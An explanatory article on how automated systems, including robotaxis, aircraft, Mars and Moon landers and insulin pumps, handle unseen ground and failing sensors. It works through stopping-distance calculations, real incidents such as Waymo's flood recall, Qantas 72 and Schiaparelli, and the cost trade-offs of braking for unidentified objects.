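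The developers reported drone flights at up to 7.8 m/s through cluttered spaces that the drone had no map of. A wheeled robot using the same method reached 2 m/s, the limit they had set for it. These results show that keeping a stopping path needn't make a vehicle slow. They are weaker evidence for busy streets, where other road users can move into the known-free ground that the stopping path crosses, so that it no longer protects the vehicle.

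### How far a vehicle can see limits its speed

The distance a vehicle needs to stop has two parts. During the delay *t* between detecting a hazard and braking, it travels *vt* at its current speed *v*. Under a constant deceleration *a*, it then travels another *v*²/(2*a*). If the known-free ground ahead has length *d*, the vehicle can stop within it only if

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d*.

Solving for the speed gives a maximum of

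*v* = *a*(√(*t*² + 2*d*/*a*) − *t*).

If a vehicle brakes firmly at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 seconds, it can stop within 30 metres of ground known to be clear from about 16 m/s (36 mph), and within 10 metres from about 8 m/s (19 mph). Cutting the distance to a third only halves the speed because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

Braking deceleration and reaction delay matter as much as the sensor's range. On a wet road that halves the available braking to 3 m/s², the maximum safe speed for a 30-metre sight distance falls to 12 m/s. It also falls to 12 m/s on a dry road if the delay grows from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, for instance if the software pauses to confirm a detection, as Uber's did in Tempe. A planner that assumes dry-road deceleration in all weather will drive too fast for its sight distance when it rains.

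FASTER has to respect the same limit, but it shows that a planner can drive faster if it treats stopping as a backup. A car that intends to stop at the edge of the known ground on every cycle would have to brake comfortably, say at 2 m/s², which allows only 10 m/s with 30 metres of known ground ahead. If the car rarely uses the stop, the planner can count on the full 6 m/s² of braking and drive at 16 m/s.

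The formula assumes that anything beyond the known ground is standing still. On a narrow lane, an oncoming driver may come round the same bend, and if both vehicles have to stop in the 30 metres between them, each has 15. The limit then drops to about 11 m/s. A child behind a parked van is harder to handle, because the hidden ground is beside the car and only a metre or two from its path. Applied strictly, the rule would slow a car to walking pace beside every row of parked vehicles. Designers therefore have to make assumptions about how likely a person is to be there and how fast they might come out.

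Some researchers try to fill in the hidden area instead. Mohan works on networks that predict the full shape of partly hidden objects, and reports that one of them improved the outlining of such objects by about 5 percentage points. People labelling training images have to guess at what they can't see, so Mohan and colleagues built a synthetic data set in which the hidden shapes are known. Such a prediction is useful for deciding where to slow down, but it should not turn an unknown cell into a free one, because the planner would then count a guess about the ground as part of its stopping distance. Mohan also plans to study robots that move themselves or their sensors to get a better view, as a driver does when edging out of a side road.

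### Holes, glass and grass

An occupancy grid based on hits and misses can mark a hole as free space. Many indoor robots have a single laser that scans horizontally a little above the floor. When such a robot faces a descending staircase, the beam passes over the steps and hits the wall beyond, so the software records a miss in every cell above the drop. After two scans, those cells have an occupancy probability of 0.31, and the robot has mapped the staircase as free. Robot vacuum cleaners avoid falls with separate sensors that point down at the floor and stop the robot when they no longer detect it.

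A three-dimensional lidar can see into a hole only from nearby. Seen from a height *h*, a hole of width *w* at distance *D* fills an angle of roughly *hw*/*D*², so doubling the distance cuts the angle to a quarter. For a lidar two metres up with beams 0.4 degrees apart, a one-metre hole at 30 metres fills only about 0.12 degrees and can easily fall between two beams. At about 16 metres it fills 0.4 degrees, enough to guarantee that one beam hits it. At 10 metres it fills about one degree, and two or three beams hit it.

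Sixteen metres of sight distance limits the vehicle to about 11 m/s, even if the same lidar detects lorries at 200 metres. A vehicle's safe speed therefore depends on the hardest-to-see hazard it must avoid, which a single range figure for a sensor doesn't show. Designers can gain some sight distance by looking for missing ground. If a beam should have met the road at 25 metres and no echo comes from there, the software can mark those cells as unknown. This rule also produces false alarms, because it flags hillcrests, puddles and fresh black asphalt.

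Glass causes a similar error. A laser beam that strikes a pane nearly head-on may return an echo, but at most other angles the light passes through and returns from the room behind. A robot driving past a glass wall might record one hit and three misses in a cell, which gives log-odds of −0.35, or a probability of 0.41 that the cell is occupied, even though the hit was the only correct reading. The error arises partly from treating all readings as equally informative, when an echo from a pane is stronger evidence of an obstacle than a beam passing through is of empty space. Adding ultrasonic sensors can help, because glass reflects sound well.

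Tall grass causes the opposite error. It returns many echoes, so the grid fills with occupied cells and a field robot stops when it could easily push through. (Smoke can also look solid to a lidar.) The pattern of echoes helps a little to distinguish grass from a wall, because some beams pass between the stems and reach the ground. A colour or infrared camera can identify living plants. But neither method can rule out a rock or a ditch underneath, so the label "grass" justifies only driving slowly and stopping on contact.

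### Gaps in a rover's view of Mars

Planetary rovers have relied mainly on pairs of cameras to map terrain. Stereo software finds the same small patch of ground in the left and right images and calculates its distance from the shift between them. This fails in deep shadow and on smooth sand, where every patch looks alike, leaving gaps in the map. Rocks also leave gaps because they block the view. If a camera is mounted two metres up, a half-metre rock six metres away hides the two metres of ground behind it.

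Software can fill a small gap in the map by interpolating between the heights on either side. This is reasonable for a few centimetres of sand, but across a wider gap it can map a trench as continuous ground. Interpolation is a form of the free-space assumption, and it is harder to notice because the finished map contains no unknown cells. A more careful design fills only gaps smaller than a wheel, leaves larger ones unknown, and keeps the route away from them until the rover has taken another pair of images from a new position.

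Even where stereo matching succeeds, the depth error grows with the square of distance. With cameras 0.4 metres apart, a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a matching error of a quarter of a pixel, the depth error is under 2 centimetres at 5 metres but 25 centimetres at 20 metres. So even if a rover has a measurement for every cell at 20 metres, the measurements can be too imprecise to show whether a wheel-sized rock is there.

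Rovers can follow a cautious policy because they drive slowly, have no traffic behind them, and can stop and wait for engineers on Earth to study the images. A robotaxi on a wet 40 mph road has none of these advantages.

### Waymo and floodwater

Water combines several of these problems. A still surface can reflect a laser beam away, so that no echo returns, or onto a wall, whose mirror image then appears below the road. Even a system that recognises water correctly detects only its surface, while the danger to the car depends on its depth.

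An empty Waymo car drove into a flood on 20 April 2026 even though it had recognised the water. The flood swept the car into Salado Creek in San Antonio, but no one was injured, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA describes the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for a potentially impassable flooded lane on faster roads. The company's Safety Board decided on the recall four days after the incident. The recall covers all 3,791 driving systems fitted to vehicles capable of driverless operation, because they shared the faulty software.

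The car treated the flood as it should treat a puddle, by slowing and driving through. At 40 mph, a car with a half-second delay needs about 36 metres to stop on a dry road and 62 metres if a wet road halves its deceleration. The filing doesn't give the distance at which the car detected the water. But since the car slowed and then proceeded, it probably had room to stop and lacked a rule requiring it to.

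A car with a detailed map could in principle estimate the depth of floodwater on a road by comparing the height of the water's edge with the mapped height of the road's lowest point. If the road dips 60 centimetres below the waterline, the car should turn back. However, the estimate will be wrong if the flood has washed out the road, and it doesn't account for the current. The sensible default is therefore to stay out of water of unknown depth in an unlit dip, though it is difficult to apply this rule without stopping at every puddle.

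Waymo's interim remedy, the restrictions it imposed that day and changes to the cars' maps, kept the cars away from water but did not change how they assessed it. The cars continued to make two kinds of error: stopping for water they could have crossed and driving into water they should have avoided. In early May, one blocked a lane in Austin where water covered the road, while witnesses said human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*. On 20 May, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush. Waymo said one car needed recovery and "a handful" of others were held up, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026). One of the newspaper's journalists was in a car that drove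 through flooded streets several times before leaving her stranded.

WSB-TV's *Waymos back online in Atlanta after flooding, safety concerns* (2026) attributes some of the Atlanta stoppages to the cars being unable to gauge the water's depth. This is the station's explanation, not Waymo's, but it is consistent with a system that can detect water but not measure its depth. According to Government Technology, cars with passengers had already become stuck in floodwater in Phoenix, including during a storm the previous September that led to a three-day pause.

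The final remedy remains unclear. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that Waymo had not yet supplied one and required an amended report describing it. By September, Waymo had updated its software to detect floodwater better and adjust the car's route, and had resumed service in San Antonio (CultureMap San Antonio, *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident*, 2026). In October it opened the San Antonio service to all riders. The software update may be all or part of the final remedy, but the news reports do not connect it with the amended report that NHTSA required.

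A storm on 18 November left at least five Waymo cars immobile on flooded streets in San Francisco, according to the mayor, whom Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) cites. One passenger's car stood at a flooded junction for half an hour before Waymo's staff moved it remotely to the right-hand lane. On Oak Street, another car stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes (Barmann, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, 2026). These cars seem to have stopped where the one in San Antonio drove on, which would be safer but would still obstruct traffic. However, the reports don't separate cars that the software stopped from cars that the water disabled, so they can't show whether the new software assessed the water correctly.

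Waymo had been watching that storm for hours and had reduced the number of cars on the road, but it did not suspend service until about 11 a.m., when cars were already stuck. Five days later, with more storms forecast, it paused service at 4 a.m., before the worst of the weather, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Flooded roads are rare across the more than half a million trips Waymo provides each week, but they are common during storms because heavy rain exposes every car in a city to the same hazard within the same few hours.

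## What does a system do when a sensor goes silent or gives impossible readings?

Waymo's cars detected the floodwater but lacked a suitable rule for it. When a sensor fails, the data themselves are missing or wrong, but a controller that runs 25 times a second still needs a value each time.

The software first has to detect the problem. A timer is enough to detect silence. If a reading arrives, the software can check whether the value is possible, whether it has changed faster than the real quantity could, and whether it agrees with other sensors. Designers set the limit for each check in advance, based on what they expect in normal operation. Once a reading fails a check, the software has six common responses, and many systems combine several.

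| Response | What the controller uses | What has to be true for this to work |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | The last good reading | The quantity barely changes during the gap |
| Extrapolate | A prediction from earlier readings or other sensors | The prediction's errors stay small for as long as the gap lasts |
| Substitute | A value fixed in advance | That value is safe, or close to the truth, whenever the software uses it |
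| Vote | The middle or average of several sensors | Most of the sensors are right and they do not fail together |
| Reject outliers | The system's own estimate, without the odd reading | The estimate is better than the reading |
| Leave the mode | A simpler controller, or a person | The simpler mode is safe with the data that remain |

The right-hand column lists the assumption about the world behind each response. A response fails when its assumption is false, and the software usually can't detect this because the missing or rejected reading may be the only evidence against the assumption.

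### Holding the last value

The simplest response is to keep using the last reading, which often works well for short gaps. The error is at most the length of the gap multiplied by the fastest rate at which the quantity can change. A heating controller can keep using a room temperature reading for several minutes. If a car is closing on a braking lorry at 5 m/s, a distance reading that is one second old is 5 metres too long.

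The software also needs a rule for what to accept when a hold ends. That rule was the weak point on Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008. At 37,000 feet, the aircraft pitched nose down without a command from the pilots. According to ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of Australia's transport safety investigator, the movement threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. It injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew.

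The A330 has three units that supply air data to its flight computers. One of them had started sending brief false readings, or spikes, which it marked as valid. It probably produced many of them by labelling one quantity's value as another quantity. The important spikes were in the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A wing stalls if this angle is too large, so the computers push the nose down when the angle exceeds a limit.

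The computers normally used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and compared both with the middle value of all three. If either differed too much from the middle value, the computers held the last valid value for 1.2 seconds. If a reading stayed out of range for more than one second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.

These rules handled a single spike, which was over before the hold ended, and a permanent error, which led to rejection. But when the 1.2-second hold ended, the computers accepted the next average without comparing it with the third sensor or limiting how far it could jump, so a new spike at that moment went straight into the calculation.

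The ATSB describes a simulation in which Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down. The real angle was about 2.3 degrees and the spike was 50.6 degrees, so their average was about 26 degrees. Two automatic protections then moved the elevators a total of 10 degrees to push the nose down. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots could not control the aircraft's pitch with their sidesticks.

The designers had in effect assumed that a fault would either pass quickly or persist, but this one kept coming and going. Each spike was too short to trigger the one-second rejection, but there were so many that one eventually coincided with the end of a hold. The computers could have caught that spike by repeating the comparison with the third sensor before they accepted a new value.

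The accident was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft, or about 4 in 100 million hours. Certification guidance allowed up to 10 in 100 million hours for failures of this severity, so it would be unfair to call the design careless. Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm so that wrong data from any one unit do not affect it, according to the ATSB (2011).

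### Extrapolating from the last good data

Extrapolation allows for change during the gap. A car that loses its satellite position, for example, can estimate its movement from an accelerometer. The software adds up the measured acceleration to get speed, then adds up the speed to get position. Any constant error in the accelerometer, known as a bias, goes through both steps. A bias *b* produces a speed error of *bt* after *t* seconds and a position error of

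½*bt*².

An accelerometer bias of 0.05 m/s² puts the position off by 2.5 metres after 10 seconds and by 90 metres after 60, because the error grows with the square of the time. An undetected tilt of 0.3 degrees has the same effect even if the accelerometer is good, because the sensor picks up a small part of gravity and the software counts it as sideways acceleration.

If the tilt estimate drifts, the error grows even faster. A gyroscope, which measures rotation, might have a bias of 0.01 degrees per second. The resulting position error is about 0.3 metres after 10 seconds, but it grows with the cube of time and reaches about 62 metres after a minute.

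Extrapolation therefore needs a time limit, which designers can calculate from the error they can tolerate. If a car must know its sideways position to within half a metre to stay in its lane, a sideways bias of 0.05 m/s² produces that error after √(2 × 0.5/0.05), or about 4.5 seconds. The limit must also leave time to stop. A car braking at 6 m/s² from 20 m/s takes 3.3 seconds to stop, so to stay in its lane it must start braking little more than a second after losing its position data.

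### When a missing signal means "occupied"

Substituting a fixed value works well if one value is safe in every situation. In train detection, for example, railways can treat a track that might be occupied as occupied, because stopping a train is normally safe.

Engineers divide railway track into sections, each with its own track circuit. A transmitter sends an electrical signal into the rails at one end of the section, and a receiver at the other end picks it up. While the signal arrives, it keeps a relay energised, and the system treats the section as clear. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal. The relay drops, and the system treats the section as occupied. A broken wire or a failed transmitter also removes the signal, so the system responds as if a train were there. This can delay following trains unnecessarily, but it doesn't send one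 into a train ahead.

This rule covers silence, but it can't protect against a false signal that looks like a real one. On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stationary one near Fort Totten station, killing nine people, including the moving train's operator. NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) traces the false signal to the track circuit's electronics. A transistor in the transmitter was producing unwanted pulses, which reached the receiver through the metal equipment rack instead of the rails, so no train could divert them. Because the pulses had the right frequency and timing, the receiver kept the relay energised.

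Five days earlier, technicians had finished replacing part of the circuit and raised the transmitter's power from 30 to 55 per cent to make it work reliably. At the higher setting, the pulses became strong enough to count as a signal. From then on, the circuit missed almost every train that passed over it.

A train in a section that appears empty receives no speed command, and the default response to a missing command is to stop, which is sensible for a train without instructions. Most trains had enough momentum to roll into the next section, where the system detected them again. But train 214 was moving slowly behind another train, and it stopped entirely within the faulty section, where the system could not detect it. The system then sent the train behind it a command to travel at 55 mph.

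The speed calculation also used only the current state of each section, not which sections had been occupied a moment earlier. A train cannot disappear from the middle of a railway line, so a rule that a train must next appear in the same section or a neighbouring one could have exposed the fault.

The control centre's software tracked trains from section to section, but if it lost every sign of a train for 30 seconds, it deleted the train from the display without an alarm. This rule was meant to remove "ghost" trains created by faulty circuits, and it removed more than 1,000 of them a week. It could also delete a real train standing in a faulty section. The software also raised about 8,000 track circuit alarms a week, and the NTSB concluded that the controllers could not have been expected to recognise the danger.

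After two near-collisions in 2005, the transit authority developed a more thorough test that could have found the fault. None of the technicians whom investigators interviewed knew about the test.

### Substituting the maximum reading on Mars

Most quantities have no value that is always safe to substitute for a missing reading. For example, the European Space Agency (ESA) lost its Schiaparelli test lander on Mars on 19 October 2016 after the software filled a gap in the readings of the lander's rotation rate with a constant. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), who chaired an inquiry as ESA's inspector general, reconstructs the descent step by step in its report, *EXOMARS 2016*.

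When the parachute opened, the lander swung faster than its gyroscope could measure. The sensor reached its maximum reading and set a flag. While the flag was set, the software calculated the lander's orientation as if it were rotating steadily at the maximum rate, although it was swinging back and forth. The result was wrong by about 165 degrees, so the software treated the lander as almost upside down.

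Engineers believed that the flag would stay set for 15 milliseconds, but nobody had measured this when they accepted the sensor. According to ESA's statement after the crash, it stayed set for about one second (quoted in Lakdawalla, 2016). An error of 165 degrees in one second implies an error of about 2.5 degrees in 15 milliseconds. The inquiry thought that the lander would probably have touched down safely in that case.

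The swinging soon died down, but the software's estimate of the lander's orientation was still wrong. About a minute after the parachute deployed, the lander switched on its radar, which correctly measured the distance to the ground along the lander's axis. To calculate altitude, the software multiplied this distance by the cosine of the estimated angle between the axis and the vertical. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so a distance of 4 kilometres became an altitude of about −3.9 kilometres.

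The software compared the radar with its own estimate, and the check failed for more than five seconds. The software then used the radar data anyway, because the designers had reasoned that the lander could not land without them. The calculated altitude was below zero, which met the conditions for releasing the parachute. This large negative value also satisfied the rule for switching off the thrusters, which depended on the lander's energy, calculated from its speed and altitude. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, the thrusters fired for 3 seconds instead of 30. The lander fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at an estimated 540 km/h.

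The inquiry also faulted the computer model of the parachute, which had predicted much gentler motion. A NASA team ran simulations with a more detailed model, and in many of them the lander rotated faster than the gyroscope could measure. Because the project's model had not predicted this, the designers did not guard against saturation.

### Blank inputs in learned models

Learned driving models also receive substitute values. A neural network usually takes an input of fixed size, so when a camera fails, the software has to fill in the missing image, often with zeros, which produce a black image. A network trained only with working cameras has seen no examples in which black means "no data", so it may treat the image as a dark scene with nothing in it.

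Developers can blank out a camera or lidar at random during training so that the network learns to rely on the remaining sensors, much as some legged robots can walk without vision by using the sensors in their joints. This prepares the network for a completely missing sensor, but not necessarily for a frozen picture or a lens half covered in mud. Mohan's results for sensor failures measure how well a model labels a scene, which is not a direct measure of how well it drives. A model could lose a few points by misjudging the edges of buildings or by missing a cyclist on the side where the camera failed. Only a test in which the vehicle's own actions affect what happens next would show how much such errors affect driving.

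### Voting among several sensors

Comparing two sensors can show that they disagree, but not which one is wrong. With three, the software can use the median, or middle value, and a single faulty sensor can't move it outside the range of the two good readings. For readings of 50.6, 2.3 and 2.3 degrees, the median is 2.3 and the average is 18.4. If the A330's computers had used the median of the three angles of attack, the spikes on flight 72 would not have pushed the nose down.

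Airbus used the median for most other flight data, but not here because of where the sensors are placed. Sensor 1 is on the left side of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. If the aircraft flies slightly sideways, the airflow can affect both right-hand sensors in the same way. The median would then be one of their wrong values, even if sensor 1 was the most accurate. Averaging one sensor from each side reduced this error, but it also let a single faulty sensor contribute half of the result. The designers relied on the hold to keep bad readings out.

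Voting is therefore reliable only to the extent that the sensors fail independently. Three identical sensors can ice up together, and three cameras facing the sun can all miss the same pedestrian. Airbus had recognised that two angle-of-attack readings might be wrong in the same way and cause the computers to reject the correct one. It judged this extremely improbable, which under the certification guidance meant less than once in a billion flight hours. Such an estimate is much easier to defend for separate hardware faults than for a shared cause such as weather.

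Adding computers doesn't help if they all follow the same faulty rule. The A330 has three primary flight computers, each with two channels that check one another. Separate teams wrote the software for the two channels, but they worked from the same specification, so both channels contained the same gap at the end of the hold. After the first pitch-down, the channels disagreed slightly because they had sampled the spikes at different moments. The system treated this as a fault and passed control to another computer. Less than three minutes later, with that computer in control, the nose went down again.

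### Rejecting a correct reading on the Moon

An outlier filter compares each new measurement *z* with the value *ẑ* that the system expected, and ignores the measurement if

|*z* − *ẑ*| > *L*,

where *L* is the largest difference the designers consider plausible. This protects the estimate from a faulty sensor, as long as the estimate is good. If the estimate is wrong by more than *L*, the filter rejects every correct reading. The estimate then receives no correction and can drift further from the truth, so the filter may never accept the sensor again.

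The Hakuto-R Mission 1 lander seems to have rejected accurate altitude readings on 26 April 2023. The Japanese company that built it, ispace (2023), reported that the lander passed over a cliff about 3 kilometres high at the rim of a crater. The measured altitude rose sharply because the ground had dropped away. The difference from the expected altitude exceeded the filter's limit, so the software treated the sensor as faulty and ignored its readings from then on.

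According to SpaceNews, the altitude calculated from the lander's motion sensors had converged with the laser rangefinder's readings earlier in the descent. The two could still diverge later, because motion sensors can track how far a lander has descended but cannot detect a change in the height of the ground below. The laser could detect such a change, but the filter discarded its readings just when they showed one.

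The lander slowed to less than 1 m/s, as planned, and calculated that it had reached the surface when it was still about 5 kilometres up. It went on descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell. (The cliff accounts for about 3 of the 5 kilometres, and ispace does not explain the rest.)

The company had changed the landing site after completing its main design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately represent the terrain on the new route. The filter's limit may have been reasonable for the original site. If so, a change that seemed to affect only navigation also invalidated a software safety check, without any change to the code.

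### Doubting the estimate as well as the sensor

On both the Hakuto-R and Schiaparelli landers, the measured distance to the ground disagreed with an estimate calculated from motion-sensor data. Hakuto-R discarded the measurement, while Schiaparelli used it even though the consistency check had failed. Both measurements were correct, but neither system was designed to check its own estimate for errors, so swapping their rules would not have solved the problem in general. Accepting the correct radar distance did not help Schiaparelli because it kept combining that distance with a false orientation.

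A better rule would also use the pattern of the disagreement. A loose connection tends to produce scattered values, whereas a cliff produces one jump followed by readings that change smoothly at the expected rate. If the rejected readings agree with one another for long enough, the software should check whether its own estimate is wrong. It could run a second estimate based on the rejected sensor and compare both estimates with the other evidence.

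Both landers had evidence that their estimates were wrong. Schiaparelli calculated that it was nearly upside down, but its radar was receiving echoes from the ground, which Tolker-Nielsen notes was incompatible with that orientation. Hakuto-R kept descending after its calculated altitude had reached zero, which a lander standing on the surface could not do.

The Schiaparelli inquiry recommended checks for contradictory readings, including a negative altitude and a fall from 3.7 kilometres to below zero in one second. A negative altitude above the local surface is always an error, because a lander can't be below the ground. Whether a sudden change is an error depends on the terrain. A falling lander can't lose 3.7 kilometres in a second, but its distance to the ground below can change by that much at a cliff. Hakuto-R crashed because its software treated a real jump of about 3 kilometres as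 a fault. Designers who copy the recommendation need to be careful about which altitude they mean.

Relaxing a limit is also risky. If Hakuto-R's filter had accepted any jump in the readings, a single false one could have made the lander shut down its engine too early or run it too long. The filter was meant to keep the lander stable if the sensor failed, and it might have saved a mission where that happened.

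After the crash, ispace changed the software and chose the approach to the next landing site more carefully, its chief technology officer told Nature in an interview reported in Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again*. SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace’s Mission 2* (2025) reports that the company says the software fixes worked on Mission 2 in June 2025, though that lander also crashed, for a different reason.

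### Leaving the mode

On ispace's Mission 2, valid readings from the laser rangefinder arrived too late for the lander to slow down. ispace (2025) ruled out the guidance software and concluded that the rangefinder had probably deteriorated in flight or performed worse than expected from the start. According to Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing*, the lander was 193 metres above the surface and descending at 42 m/s when it sent its last data. At that speed it was less than five seconds from impact. To stop in that distance, it would have needed enough thrust to cancel the Moon's gravity and decelerate steadily at about 4.6 m/s².

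A system can switch to a simpler mode only if that mode is safe, and a lander in the last seconds of its descent has no such mode. It can't hover while it waits for data, because its fuel is limited. It needs protection earlier, either from a second type of sensor or from a decision to abort while it still has enough height and fuel.

Aircraft have more options, such as switching to simpler control rules. During the second pitch-down on Qantas 72, accumulated faults caused the flight computers to do this. The switch turned off one of the two protections pushing the nose down, so the elevators moved about 6 degrees instead of 10. An autopilot can also disconnect and leave the flying to the pilots, as it did on Air France 447 in 2009 when the airspeed readings became unreliable.

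Leaving automatic mode can work when the machine controls a slow process, as an automated insulin pump does. The pump adjusts the flow of insulin every few minutes using readings from a glucose sensor under the skin. The sensor can lose contact with the pump when the wearer lies on it, and a new sensor provides no data while it warms up.

The other responses suit a pump badly. If the pump held its last rate, it might continue a high dose meant to bring down a high reading. Insulin keeps working for hours and the pump can't take it back, so the wearer's glucose could fall dangerously low. Substituting zero is safe for a short time, but a person with type 1 diabetes who receives no insulin for several hours can develop ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. Extrapolating the glucose level works for a few minutes but fails once the wearer eats.

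When automated insulin pumps stop receiving glucose readings, they fall back to a modest background, or basal, rate. After about 20 minutes without readings, Insulet's Omnipod 5 delivers either the rate its algorithm has recently been using or the rate programmed for manual use, whichever is lower. Medtronic limits its equivalent mode to 90 minutes on the MiniMed 670G and four hours on the later 780G. After that, the pump returns to its manual settings and the wearer has to take over.

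This is a better fallback than the ones on the two Moon landers or on Schiaparelli, largely because glucose changes slowly. The changes take tens of minutes, so the pump has time to wait for the sensor, sound an alarm and involve the wearer. People with diabetes also lived with fixed basal rates for years before pumps could adjust them automatically, so the fallback is an ordinary treatment with known risks.

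Falling back to the basal rate still depends on the wearer needing about as much insulin as usual for that time of day. Someone who goes for a long run after the signal drops out may need much less than the basal rate, and someone with a fever may need much more. Without a sensor reading, the pump can't detect either change, so the wearer has to notice and check with a finger-prick test.

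## Should an unknown be treated as dangerous or as harmless?

An insulin pump that loses its glucose sensor can fall back on the basal rate, which lies between a full dose and none. Similarly, a car that detects an unidentified object in its lane can slow down instead of stopping or keeping its speed. The right choice depends on how likely the object is to be dangerous and how much harm each possible mistake would cause.

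### Putting a price on each mistake

Suppose a collision costs 1,000 units. Hard braking costs 1, for the discomfort, the delay and the small risk that another vehicle hits the car from behind. Slowing gently costs 0.1 and cuts the expected cost of a collision by 80 per cent, because the car either has time to stop or hits the object less hard. If *p* is the probability that the object is a hazard, and hard braking always prevents the collision, the expected costs are:

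- Continue: 1,000*p*
- Slow down: 0.1 + 200*p*
- Brake hard: 1

Continuing and slowing have the same expected loss when 800*p* = 0.1, so *p* is 0.0125 per cent. Slowing and hard braking have the same expected loss when 200*p* = 0.9, so *p* is 0.45 per cent. Continuing is best when *p* is below 0.0125 per cent, slowing is best between the two values, and hard braking is best above 0.45 per cent.

| Probability of a hazard | Continue | Slow down | Brake hard | Cheapest |
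|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.01 | 0.102 | 1 | Continue |
| 0.05% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | Slow down |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | Slow down |
| 1% | 10 | 2.1 | 1 | Brake hard |

If the car could only continue or brake hard, it would brake once the probability that the object was dangerous reached 0.1 per cent. With the third action available, the car reacts to objects that are eight times less likely to be dangerous, but it brakes hard only when the probability is 4.5 times higher.

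In this example, slowing, the middle action, is the best choice for some values of *p* only if its penalty is less than 0.8, which is the share of the collision penalty it removes multiplied by the penalty for hard braking. Slowing also has a benefit that the calculation leaves out. The car has more time to collect readings, so the software can often tell whether the object is dangerous before the car has to brake hard.

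The harm each action could do depends on the traffic. If a lorry is following closely, the harm from braking hard might be 10 instead of 1, which raises the threshold for doing so from 0.45 to 4.95 per cent. A single fixed threshold will sometimes be wrong, even if the engineers chose it carefully.

### Chow's reject option

Pattern recognition researchers have long studied a third option, which is to decline to answer, or "reject" the input. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for when a classifier should do this. In the simplest version, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and *c* for declining. The classifier should answer only if its probability of being wrong is less than *c*.

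For two classes, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule as a pair of thresholds. A hazard classifier using this rule would label an input "hazard" if *p*, the probability that it is a hazard, is above 1 − *c*, label it "harmless" if *p* is below *c*, and reject it otherwise. Here *c* is the penalty for rejecting an input, and a wrong label has a penalty of 1. If *c* is 0.2, the classifier rejects inputs whose hazard probability is between 20 and 80 per cent. If *c* is above 0.5, it never rejects, because choosing the more likely of two classes is wrong at most half the time.

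Slowing down resembles Chow's rejection, but the penalties for errors differ. Chow's simplest model penalises both errors equally, so the range for rejection is centred on 50 per cent. In the driving example, the penalty for missing a hazard is 1,000 times the penalty for braking hard needlessly, so both thresholds fall below 1 per cent. Chow's test at *c* = 0.2 would classify an object with a 99 per cent chance of being harmless as harmless, but the car should brake hard for it.

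The second difference is that Chow's model gives rejection a fixed penalty. A hospital can leave a scan that its software can't read for a doctor, but a car keeps moving towards the object while it waits for a better answer, so slowing still carries a collision penalty of 200*p*.

### The case for "unknown means hazard"

The best argument for treating unidentified objects as hazards is that failing to brake for a dangerous object does far more harm than braking for a harmless one. With the figures above, if just one unidentified object in 200 is dangerous, braking hard for all 200 does less total harm than slowing for them, and much less than driving on.

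A car that brakes for a paper bag can drive on a few seconds later, but nobody can undo a collision. An overcautious rule is also easier to find and correct, because passengers complain about false alarms and the logs record hard braking with nothing ahead. A rule that is too lenient may go unnoticed until the car meets an object that its software misjudges, as when Waymo's software gave a utility pole a low damage score.

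This policy also works without a complete list of dangerous objects, which no designer can write.

### Phantom braking

"Phantom braking" is the popular name for a car slowing sharply for a hazard that isn't there. In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating it in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y, after complaints that it happened while adaptive cruise control was on, including as part of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving.

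NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) records that the agency closed its investigation of 695,000 Tesla cars on 29 June 2026 without requiring action from the company. NHTSA had received 1,182 complaints, and the total including Tesla's own records was about 25,900 after the agency removed duplicates. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Those figures imply decelerations from a gentle 1.5 m/s² to almost 9 m/s², close to the limit of the tyres.

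Some of the behaviour in Tesla's data was consistent with the company's move in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla changed the software in February and March 2022. Complaints had fallen to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025, but they are a poor measure of how often the cars braked because they also rose and fell with publicity.

NHTSA identified no collisions and cited "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but said that closing the case did not rule out a defect. The absence of crashes is useful evidence about the harm caused by false alarms. When an outcome has not occurred in *n* independent trials, statisticians often use 3/*n* as the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its probability. If each of the 25,900 reports represents one braking event, the limit is about one collision in 8,600 events. If a collision counts as 1,000 units of harm, the crash risk would add less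 than 0.12 units to the expected harm of each event.

This estimate is probably too favourable for driverless cars. The Tesla drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and an empty robotaxi has nobody to do that.

### Injuries from sudden stops

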